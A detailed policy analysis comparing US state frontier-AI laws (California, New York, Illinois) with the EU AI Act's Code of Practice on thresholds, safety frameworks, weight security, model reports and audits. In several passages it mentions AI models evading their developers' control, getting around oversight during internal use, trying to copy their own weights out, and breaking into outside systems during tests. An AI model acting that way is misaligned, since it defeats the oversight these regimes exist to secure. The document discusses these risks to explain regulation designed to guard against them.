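A company whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP would have no duties under the state laws, however rich it was. As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models without crossing that fixed threshold. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that new training methods have since made each operation about three times as effective. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold.

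### Are compute thresholds a good test?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training begins. The developer knows roughly how large the model will be and how much data it will use, but can't know in advance what the model will be able to do. The Commission chose compute partly because it considered it infeasible to list precisely the capabilities that make a model general-purpose, given how varied the models are (WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). A numerical threshold also limits the regulatory burden. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits California's two thresholds with "a clear and narrow scope" for now, though it says the definition of a frontier model could be better.

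One objection to these thresholds is that compute is only a rough guide to danger. Soon after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could put riskier models below 10^26 FLOP. It cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models fell below the threshold at the time, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. Anthropic's disclosure suggests the warning was right and also applies to the leading American companies.

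David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, has the opposite complaint, that a compute threshold could cover too many companies. In October 2026 he attacked a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

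Both complaints can be right, because as training gets cheaper, a low threshold catches more small companies and a high one misses more capable models. A revenue test addresses Sacks's complaint fairly well. If the states lowered their compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and kept the $500 million test, small companies would gain only the short list of duties, while large ones would have to cover models that now fall below the threshold. But some capable models would still be missed, because a capable developer with little revenue would avoid the main duties.

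The objection also has less force against the EU, where the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. This gives developers less certainty, since they can't rule out a designation by checking a model against the threshold. But the states' more certain rules now miss models that the findings in California's statute describe as its target, "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems". California's legislators foresaw part of the problem. In another finding, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed". They do not seem to have expected models *at* the frontier to fall below the threshold.

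California will have to revisit the question soon. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. The California Department of Technology, whose first recommendations on the definitions are due by 1 January 2027, must consider whether a definition is simple, whether developers can apply it before training, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, as outsiders had no good way to tell which models the law covered. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, and Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at around 3 × 10^26 FLOP until the disclosure.

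### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

Once a model is covered, its developer has to know which harms to assess. The state laws set a minimum size for a catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, but they also restrict its cause. The cause must be a frontier model that does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
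- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be foreseeable, and the developer's own conduct must contribute materially to the harm.

The AI Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition contains no numbers, but the Code makes it usable by naming four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must also look for other risks that fit the definition.

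| Harm | State laws | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Enabling attacks or accidents, including by making them easier for people with little skill |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Loss of control | Model evades its developer or user | People lose the ability to direct, change or shut down a model |
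| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |
| Other harms | Unsupervised acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft | Further systemic risks that the signatory identifies |

Manipulation is the most visible gap in the states' coverage. To close it, the states would need to add a fourth cause to their list and also use a different measure of harm. A model that helped to swing an election through thousands of tailored conversations might kill nobody and damage no property, and the result would be hard to call a single incident.

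The difference on cyberattacks may matter more in practice. If a criminal gang used a model to find weaknesses in a hospital network, reviewed its suggestions and directed each step, causing $2 billion in damage, the Code would cover the attack because the model enabled it. Under the state definition, the gang's supervision seems to take the attack outside the second cause, and a model that obeys its user has not evaded control. The state definition would probably apply if the gang had left the model to run unattended. A wide range of cases falls between these two, and lawyers could argue over how much human involvement is "meaningful".

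A risk assessment written for the Code should cover most of the risks in the state laws, if the developer also checks it against the states' list of causes and numerical thresholds. An assessment limited to the states' definition would omit manipulation and much of the cyber risk that the Code covers.

### Territory, unreleased models and research

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It covers an American developer that sells access to European customers, but generally not one that keeps its model out of the EU. New York's law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, applies if a frontier model is "operating" even partly in the state. That word could extend the law to a foreign model that a New York bank downloads and runs on its own servers, for example. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE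 Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies that develop foundation models and do business in the state to check whether they are covered.

SB 53 has no clause defining its territorial reach. This has little effect on most of the leading American developers, which are based in California or sell there, but a court would have to apply general legal principles to decide whether the law covers a foreign company with no office in the state. The statute also has an unusual exception, absent from New York's law, under which it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

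The UK's Seoul commitments cover the companies that made them and describe frontier AI by its capabilities. They have no territorial rule or compute threshold.

The state laws clearly apply before release. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and a large developer's framework must cover risks from using such models internally. Only the transparency report is tied to deployment, which means making the model available to a third party other than an outside tester. A company could use a model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report, but it would still have to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that use.

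It is less clear whether the EU's duties apply before a model is released. They fall on providers that place models on the market, and Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before then. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. But other provisions suggest that some duties can apply earlier. The two-week notice can fall due before training ends, Article 55 mentions risks that stem from a model's development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main pretraining run.

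These provisions work together reasonably well for a model that its developer intends to sell in the EU. The developer prepares during training and, when the model reaches the market, must be able to show what it did. The provisions are harder to reconcile for a model that stays inside the company. Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A recital explains a law and cannot override its articles, so a developer has a good argument that the Act does not cover a model it never releases. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which became more important in 2026, when models broke into outside companies' systems during tests.

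A separate exemption in Article 2 covers AI models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It depends on purpose, so companies and universities can both use it, but not for a model with a commercial use. New York's exemption depends instead on the institution. It covers accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI, and Empire AI, a state-backed computing consortium. A Massachusetts university that ran a frontier model partly in New York would not qualify. California has no academic exemption, but its law is unlikely to cover universities for now, because it would apply only to a university that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Even then, a university without $500 million in revenue would have only the short list of duties.

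## What a safety framework must contain

California and New York require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, and the Code requires one for models with systemic risk. The state laws specify which topics the framework must cover, and the Code also specifies what the company's policy on most of those topics must achieve.

California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" using third parties. A company whose whole policy on outside testing was "We ask independent experts to test our models when we judge it useful" would arguably meet that requirement. Under the Code, the company would normally have to bring in qualified independent evaluators whether or not it thought them useful.

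### The ten topics and their counterparts in the Code

The list of topics comes from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central section of SB 53, and New York copied the list. The EU Code of Practice's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has ten commitments, each with more specific "measures". Commitment 1 covers the framework itself and refers to later commitments for risk criteria and governance, so the right-hand column below draws on several commitments.

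| Topic | California and New York: describe the company's approach to | The Code: what a signatory must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Set measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, including one the model has not reached |
| Mitigations | Applying mitigations based on those assessments | State what each tier requires; make safeguards robust against attempts to defeat them |
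| Decision to deploy | Reviewing assessments and mitigations as part of the decision | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin |
| Third parties | Using them to assess risks and mitigations | Have independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions |
| Model weights | Securing unreleased weights against tampering or theft | Defend against at least insiders and a defined class of outside attacker |
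| Governance | Internal practices that ensure the company carries out its framework | Assign four kinds of responsibility across the company |
| Internal use | Managing catastrophic risk from it, including models that get around oversight | Take account of models the company uses itself; no separate topic |
| Incidents | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Track, document and report serious incidents |
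| Updates | Revisiting the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report | Describe the update process; assess the framework at least every 12 months |
| Standards | Incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art" |

The Code also has a few requirements that neither state's law mentions. A signatory must estimate when it will have a model that passes the next risk tier, and may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. It must say whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model. It must also choose "trigger points" during development, such as a certain amount of training compute, at which it will run quick tests for danger.

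### Thresholds and the decision to release

A risk threshold is the level of model ability at which a developer has promised to act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. The states let each developer choose that level. One developer might set its biological threshold at a model that helps a novice follow a known recipe, and another at a model that can design a new pathogen, and both would have defined a threshold. There may be an upper limit, because the threshold has to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer that set it far above the point where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths would not be doing what the statute describes. No court has yet decided how far that argument goes.

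The Code is stricter about the form of a threshold. For each of the four named risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what the current model has reached, because otherwise the framework would give no guidance about the next model. The company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and justify its claim that using the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

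A framework must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities that a determined user would find, a model may improve after the assessment, and users may break the safeguards. For example, a company might believe a model becomes dangerous once novices using it can complete 60% of the steps in a test of biological attack planning. If the company's tests have tended to understate performance by about ten percentage points, it would need to act when the measured score reaches 50%, or earlier. The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no figure.

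The Code does not set an acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level but must fix the criteria in advance, which limits their freedom to relax them just before a release. The framework's deadline helps limit that freedom too, because a signatory must have the framework formally approved at least two weeks before the model reaches the market, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model has passed the compute threshold.

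The state laws and the Code differ most in what a company must do after testing. The state laws require the framework to explain how the company reviews its assessments "as part of the decision" to deploy. A company could review them, find a serious risk and release the model anyway, unless its own framework ruled that out. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then reassess the risks.

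Measure 4.2 is the closest provision in any of these regimes to the release ban that New York dropped in its 2026 amendment. It is weaker in one respect, because the company judges the risk itself, whereas the ban would have left that judgment to a court.

The Code also requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past a model's refusals, and fine-tuning, which can train the refusals away. It suggests several methods, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data or giving vetted users access first, but doesn't require any of them.

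### Securing the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and can often remove its safety training. California and New York both require a large developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from people inside and outside the company. Neither statute sets a minimum standard for these practices, but METR notes that the developer is legally bound to follow the ones it has announced.

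The Code requires each signatory to adopt a "Security Goal" stating which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines the second group as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. A well-organised criminal gang would fit this description.

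Insiders include disgruntled staff, industrial spies and AI models, since a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company. The minimum does not include foreign intelligence services, and the Code does not name them. But a signatory has to consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what its models can do, so a company with a very capable model would struggle to justify leaving them out.

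An appendix lists measures for meeting the goal. The company must keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, run background checks on people who might get access to them, and confine models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). It can replace most of these measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective, and phase them in as the model becomes more capable. These duties last until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

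The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. This exemption will probably grow in importance, because a company's older models will drop out of the commitment as downloadable models improve. The state laws have no such exemption, although a developer could presumably write one into its own framework.

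### Governance, internal use and standards

The states require companies to describe their "internal governance practices". A company whose only safety manager reports to its head of product could comply by describing that arrangement truthfully. The Code requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the risk work, managing the risks, monitoring how others manage them, and giving the board assurance that the system is adequate. A company is presumed to comply if, among other things, a board committee oversees the risk work and the executive who monitors the risks does not also run research or products. A company may use another structure if it shows that the structure suits its organisation.

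The states are more explicit about internal use. Developers now use their own models to write code and run experiments, often before releasing them, and a model that learned to evade monitoring could do harm even if no customer had used it. Two of the ten topics therefore require the framework to explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

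The Code addresses internal use less directly. A framework must take into account the models a signatory is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using", and the rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks applies to use as well as sale. But the Code sets only one fixed deadline for the full risk assessment, which is when the model is placed on the market. Before then, the company may rely on lighter tests at trigger points it chooses. A framework written only for the Code could therefore contain little about the decision to let thousands of employees start using a new model, which the state laws address specifically.

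The two approaches also use different yardsticks for good practice. The states ask how the company incorporates official standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If every leading company uses the same weak test, that test may well be the consensus. The Code uses the "state of the art", which it defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". If researchers had published a better test, a signatory could not defend a weak one by showing that its competitors use it too.

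The Code's test is more demanding but harder to apply, because people at the forefront of a young field often disagree about which method is best. Formal standards could eventually make this easier. Under the Code's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, and a company that adopted one could also cite it in its state frameworks.

### How much detail New York wants

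New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" would make the one-sentence policy on outside testing much harder to defend. The company would presumably have to say which risks the experts test for, at what stage they test, what access they have to the model, and what the company does with their findings.

The statute does not define "in detail". The penalty clause, in the text from the New York State Senate, gives the phrase some force, because the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". A company could therefore be in breach because its framework is not detailed enough, even if it has kept every promise in it. DIGIT could clarify the requirement by rule. It could also require developers to send it their frameworks, which they now only have to publish.

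However, a more detailed framework is not necessarily a stricter one. A developer could describe a very lax biological threshold in detail and still fully meet New York's requirements, though the detail would help readers see that the threshold was lax.

California's wording also requires some minimum of detail, since a framework that said only "we take dangerous capabilities seriously" would not describe how the company approaches anything. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, treats how much detail is necessary as a choice California still has to make in implementing the law. The gap between the states could therefore narrow without either legislature amending its law.

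### Keeping to the framework

California and New York can both fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A separate clause forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer has complied.

The law excuses a false statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, but it doesn't excuse breaking the framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework to finish safety tests before staff get access to a new model, but one team switches the model on three days early by mistake. After checking its records with reasonable care, the company announces that it has complied. The announcement is excused, but the early access is still a violation. A New York court would consider the violation's severity when setting a penalty.

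Signatories of the Code must also implement their frameworks. They must assess their adherence at least once every 12 months after a model goes on the market, listing each departure from the framework and the reasons for it. If they see a risk of further departures, they must make a plan to prevent them.

The Code requires signatories to keep their frameworks up to date as well as follow them. A signatory must reassess its framework early if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy "has been or will be materially undermined". A serious incident or near miss can provide such grounds, even if it involved a similar model from another company. Under the state laws, developers must review their frameworks annually and update them "as appropriate". They must also set out any criteria that would trigger an earlier update, so a company that promised to reconsider its framework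 after a rival's accident would have to do so.

### Who gets to read it

In California and New York, the developer must publish the framework itself. It may redact passages when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must say what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, though the disclosure sections don't require it to give that text to any official.

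In the EU, the regulator sees more of the framework than the public does. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to a framework or an update within five business days of approving it. They must publish a summary at most, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company can leave commercially sensitive material out of the summary, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards. It need not publish a summary if all its models count as no more dangerous than ones it has already put through the full process.

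Californian officials may therefore know less about a company's security plans than officials in Brussels do. The Code provides for less public disclosure than SB 53, but in practice Europeans can read the Californian version online. Redactions that apply to the regulator are more serious, because officials in Sacramento cannot compare a redacted threshold with the company's test results.

### A developer loosens a threshold

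A hypothetical example illustrates the rules on changes to a framework. An American developer that has signed the Code promises stricter safeguards for any model that lets novices complete 40% of the steps in its test of biological attack planning. Its next model lets them complete 50%. On Monday, 1 March 2027, the board raises the threshold to 60%, and on 22 March the company releases the model in America and Europe without the stricter safeguards.

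**California.** The change determines whether the safeguards apply, so it is surely a "material modification". The company has 30 days, until 31 March, to publish the new framework "and a justification for that modification". It does not need approval or have to file anything about the change with OES. The statute does not define an adequate justification, and "our competitors release similar models without these safeguards" might be enough.

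On those dates, the model could be on sale for nine days while the company still promised on its website to act at 40%. That would be risky, because the transparency report is due by the day of release and must summarise the test results, so a reader could spot the 50%. The Attorney General could argue that the published threshold bound the company until it was replaced, or that leaving it online was misleading. The company would reply that a 30-day period makes sense only if a change can take effect before publication. The statute doesn't settle the point, so a careful lawyer would tell the company to publish the new threshold before releasing the model.

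**New York.** The deadline and the duty to give reasons are the same. The new framework must also describe the threshold in detail, which makes it harder to loosen the threshold through vaguer wording. If a company replaced "40% of the steps" with "substantial help to novices", that phrase alone would probably not be detailed enough. The company would have to send the change to DIGIT only if DIGIT had made a rule requiring this.

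**The EU.** The company must record the change in a changelog, with a version number, the date, and an explanation of how and why it changed the threshold. The AI Office must have access to the full text by 8 March, two weeks before the release. Signatories don't have to wait for the office's approval, but the office would have time to ask questions.

The company must also show that the new 60% threshold keeps the risk acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, and its framework as a whole must remain state of the art. If its own research suggests that models become dangerous at about 60%, the threshold leaves no margin, and the company would be in breach of the Code however well it had documented the change. The public might see none of this, or only an updated summary.

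**The United Kingdom.** No statute requires the company to file, justify or publish anything, although its Seoul pledges on transparency would still apply.

The state laws impose the same requirements whether the company tightens the threshold from 40% to 30% or loosens it from 40% to 60%. The EU procedure is also the same for both changes, but the company could justify the stricter threshold much more easily.

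### Do the state laws reward vague promises?

A company that promises to pause at 40% and fails to do so has broken the law in both California and New York, while a company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" faces little legal risk for the same conduct. Critics conclude that a law holding companies to their own promises encourages them to promise less.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, has pressed this objection hardest. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law doesn't specify how much safety is sufficient, and that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. It quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

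In July 2026, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* stated that over the previous two years each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments". It added that no existing law required safety practices to be adequate. This claim about the law is fair for the United States but too broad if it includes the EU, where the AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and the Code requires them to determine that the remaining risks are acceptable.

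The retreats show that companies loosen promises that become inconvenient. They are weaker evidence that legal liability makes companies vague, because much of that two-year period came before SB 53 took effect. Commercial pressure alone could explain them. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the newsletter modelrepublic, argues that even a company founded on safety must behave like a profit maximiser to keep the investment it needs at the frontier.

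Defenders of the state laws reply that nobody yet knows which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits leaves the public exposed. It proposes that companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. Lawmakers could then use what they learn to write better rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had already called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

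This is a good argument against writing a number like 40% into a statute in 2025, since a threshold based on that year's tests might well be useless by now. Outsiders can also compare the published frameworks, and a company that weakens its policy now has to do so in public and give a reason. Before 2026, no American law required companies to publish a framework or to explain publicly why they had weakened it.

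This answer is less convincing on vagueness, because the defenders' plan depends on specific promises. An official can check whether a company acted at 40%, but not whether it "considered appropriate measures". Lawmakers also won't learn much from ten frameworks that all use that phrase. Checking is also the weaker part of SB 53. ARI points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie report also says that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and that SB 53 should not be the last step.

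The Code deals with vagueness more directly because it requires measurable tiers, and "appropriate measures" does not qualify as one. A signatory can still pick a weak tier, but it must defend its choice to a regulator who has the full text. This check works only if the regulator has enough staff to read those texts critically. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

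OpenAI, which is bound by SB 53, said in August 2026 that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). California could start to make the law less vague by restoring the words "in specific detail", which its legislators deleted in 2025. Companies would still choose their own thresholds, but the Attorney General would have a better chance of telling when a company had crossed its own.

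## Model reports, outside evaluation and audits

The developer that raised its biological threshold from 40% to 60% on 1 March 2027 is due to release its model, which scored 50%, on 22 March. It is a large American company that has signed the Code, and its model is above 10^26 FLOP. By the release date, it needs a public transparency report for California and New York, and a Model Report for the AI Office. For the Model Report, it will normally have had outside evaluators at work since February.

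### What the states make public

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven items with a new model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate give the same list: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. Hardly any of this concerns safety. If a start-up with $100 million in revenue released a model that helps people design pathogens, it could leave the danger out of its report, though it could not lie about it.

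A large developer must add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which it involved third-party evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for this model. The company in the example would have to summarise its biological test and the score of 50%, but not justify releasing the model.

The report is due by the time the company deploys the model. Access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so the company can give the model to outside testers in February without publishing the report. If it lets a few customers use the model for their own work on 8 March, the report is due by that day.

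After release, the company must issue a new report only when it deploys a "substantially modified" version, and its own framework explains how it decides which changes are substantial. Neither California nor New York expressly requires it to revise the March report if researchers show in June that the biological test badly understated the model's abilities. The ban on misleading statements would become relevant if the company kept repeating the old result.

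### The case a company makes to the AI Office

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a company's Model Report to give "a detailed justification" of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In this case, it would have to explain why novices completing 50% of the steps still leaves an adequate safety margin, and what could change that, such as a new tool that lets the model search laboratory protocols.

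As evidence, the company must report all evaluation results relevant to the risks, how it scored them, how they compare with human performance where that applies, and how it "elicited" the model. Elicitation is technical work to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools or more computing time. Under the Code, this work should match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. The report must also compare the risks of the fully elicited model with the risks once safeguards are in place.

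The model report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples could be more useful to an official than the score because they might show, for example, that a model scored 50% because it refused half the questions or because the test software had a bug.

Other parts of the report go beyond risk testing:

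- the model's architecture, training method and data, at a high level;
- the principles the model should follow, and its system prompt, meaning the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything;
- the safeguards and security measures, with the limitations of the safeguards;
- the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ.

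Officials in Brussels thus get some warning of models that do not exist yet, which neither state asks for.

The AI Office may not get the evidence before Europeans start using the model. A signatory to the Code commits to create the report before the model goes on the market, but has until release to give the office access to it. The signatory can take up to 15 business days longer if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately supplies an interim report. The interim report must contain the justification for releasing the model and any material changes to the risk landscape, but need not include the test results. A company could therefore release a model on 22 March and deliver the rest of the report in mid-April. In either case, the Code does not require the office's approval before release.

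| | California and New York | EU, for signatories of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where needed |
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Depth | Summaries of assessments and results | Full relevant results, samples and a justification |
| Redactions | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other laws | Only those that national security laws require |
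| Updates | New report for a substantially modified model | When the justification weakens; normally every six months for the most capable models |

The rules for updating reports differ more than the table shows. In the EU, a signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think the justification "has been materially undermined". Grounds can include an incident with a similar model, access to additional tools, or a better evaluation method that casts doubt on the old results. The June finding, which would change nothing in the states, would probably require an update in the EU. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish updating the report before it puts the changed version on the market.

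For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months, which in the example means by 22 September. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the Code because companies "must publish" summaries of their Model Reports. It omits that the Code requires these summaries only where systemic risks make them necessary, a condition that also applies to frameworks. This condition matters little for the company in the example, because California and New York already require it to publish. But a European developer that stays out of the American market could publish much less.

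### Filings on internal use

If the company's engineers had been using the model to write code since January, the company would owe OES and DIGIT the quarterly summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, unless it had set another schedule in California and got one approved in New York.

The schedule provides less information than it seems to, because neither clause sets how often a developer must assess the risk. If a developer commits in its framework to one assessment of internal use a year, it may have only one to summarise, and it would break the law only if it did less than it had committed to. The redaction rules apply to documents that a developer publishes, so they give it no express right to redact parts of these filings. But a developer that writes its own summary already has a good deal of control over what it includes.

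New York allows DIGIT to pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. California's equivalent clause covers incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention internal-use summaries. A summary submitted in New York may therefore reach more officials than one submitted in California.

Illinois's SB 315 adds a third filing, to the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines the other two states' wording, with a schedule "specified by" the developer but also "agreed upon by the Agency", which leaves it unclear who makes the final decision on the schedule.

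The Code has no quarterly filing, but its Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. California and New York officials could therefore learn about risks from internal use in early 2027, though in less depth than a Model Report would provide. The AI Office would have to wait for the Model Report, which would not be due if the company never put the model on the EU market.

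### Outside evaluators under the Code

California and New York require a large developer to disclose the extent to which it involved third-party evaluators. A developer that involved none can comply by saying so, unless it promised otherwise in its framework. Neither state defines who counts as a third party, so a close commercial partner might qualify.

The Code requires companies to use qualified independent external evaluators in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and it must not control how they reach their conclusions. The company chooses the evaluators, but it must explain its choice in the Model Report and include their reports where confidentiality allows.

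Outside evaluators have often had limited access to models, which weakens their results. When a model refuses a request, a tester who can use only the public version may be unable to tell whether the model has the dangerous knowledge. The Code therefore calls for adequate access, including, as appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Evaluators also need enough information, computing power and engineering support.

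Evaluators also need adequate time. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods, so a company could defend a shorter period for a simple test. In the running example, evaluators would have the model from Monday, 22 February, through Friday, 19 March. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train the model on the questions used to test it.

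There are two exceptions. One applies when a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The company may then proceed, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the absence of evaluators in its Model Report.

The other exception is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have been through the Code's full risk process, though one released before the Code came out in July 2025 can also qualify if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

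- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm;
- it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- no known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The comparison applies to each risk separately. If the company releases a cheaper version in the autumn that is weaker at biology but clearly better at finding software flaws, it can skip the outside biological tests but not the cyber ones. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the process it skipped. This sensibly avoids retesting every small variant, but it makes outside testing depend heavily on the company's own benchmarks.

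After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators for what they publish if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. California and New York have no similar requirements.

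The Code's standard already has some use beyond its signatories. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares these appendices with the practices of eight developers, including Meta, which has not signed the Code.

A company can also use one outside evaluation under several regimes. If it commissions an evaluation for the Code, it can describe the same evaluation in its state transparency reports. A test that AISI carries out by agreement could presumably be used for both, if it met the Code's conditions on access and independence.

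### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois has gone further than any other state in requiring outside audits of AI developers. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Illinois, a large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as one if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

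The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet that requirement by bringing in specialists.

The auditor then gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor checks compliance with section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the internal-use summaries, the limits on redaction and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the audit does not directly cover whether the developer reported incidents on time. The auditor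 would still look at how the developer handles incidents, because the framework has to address that.

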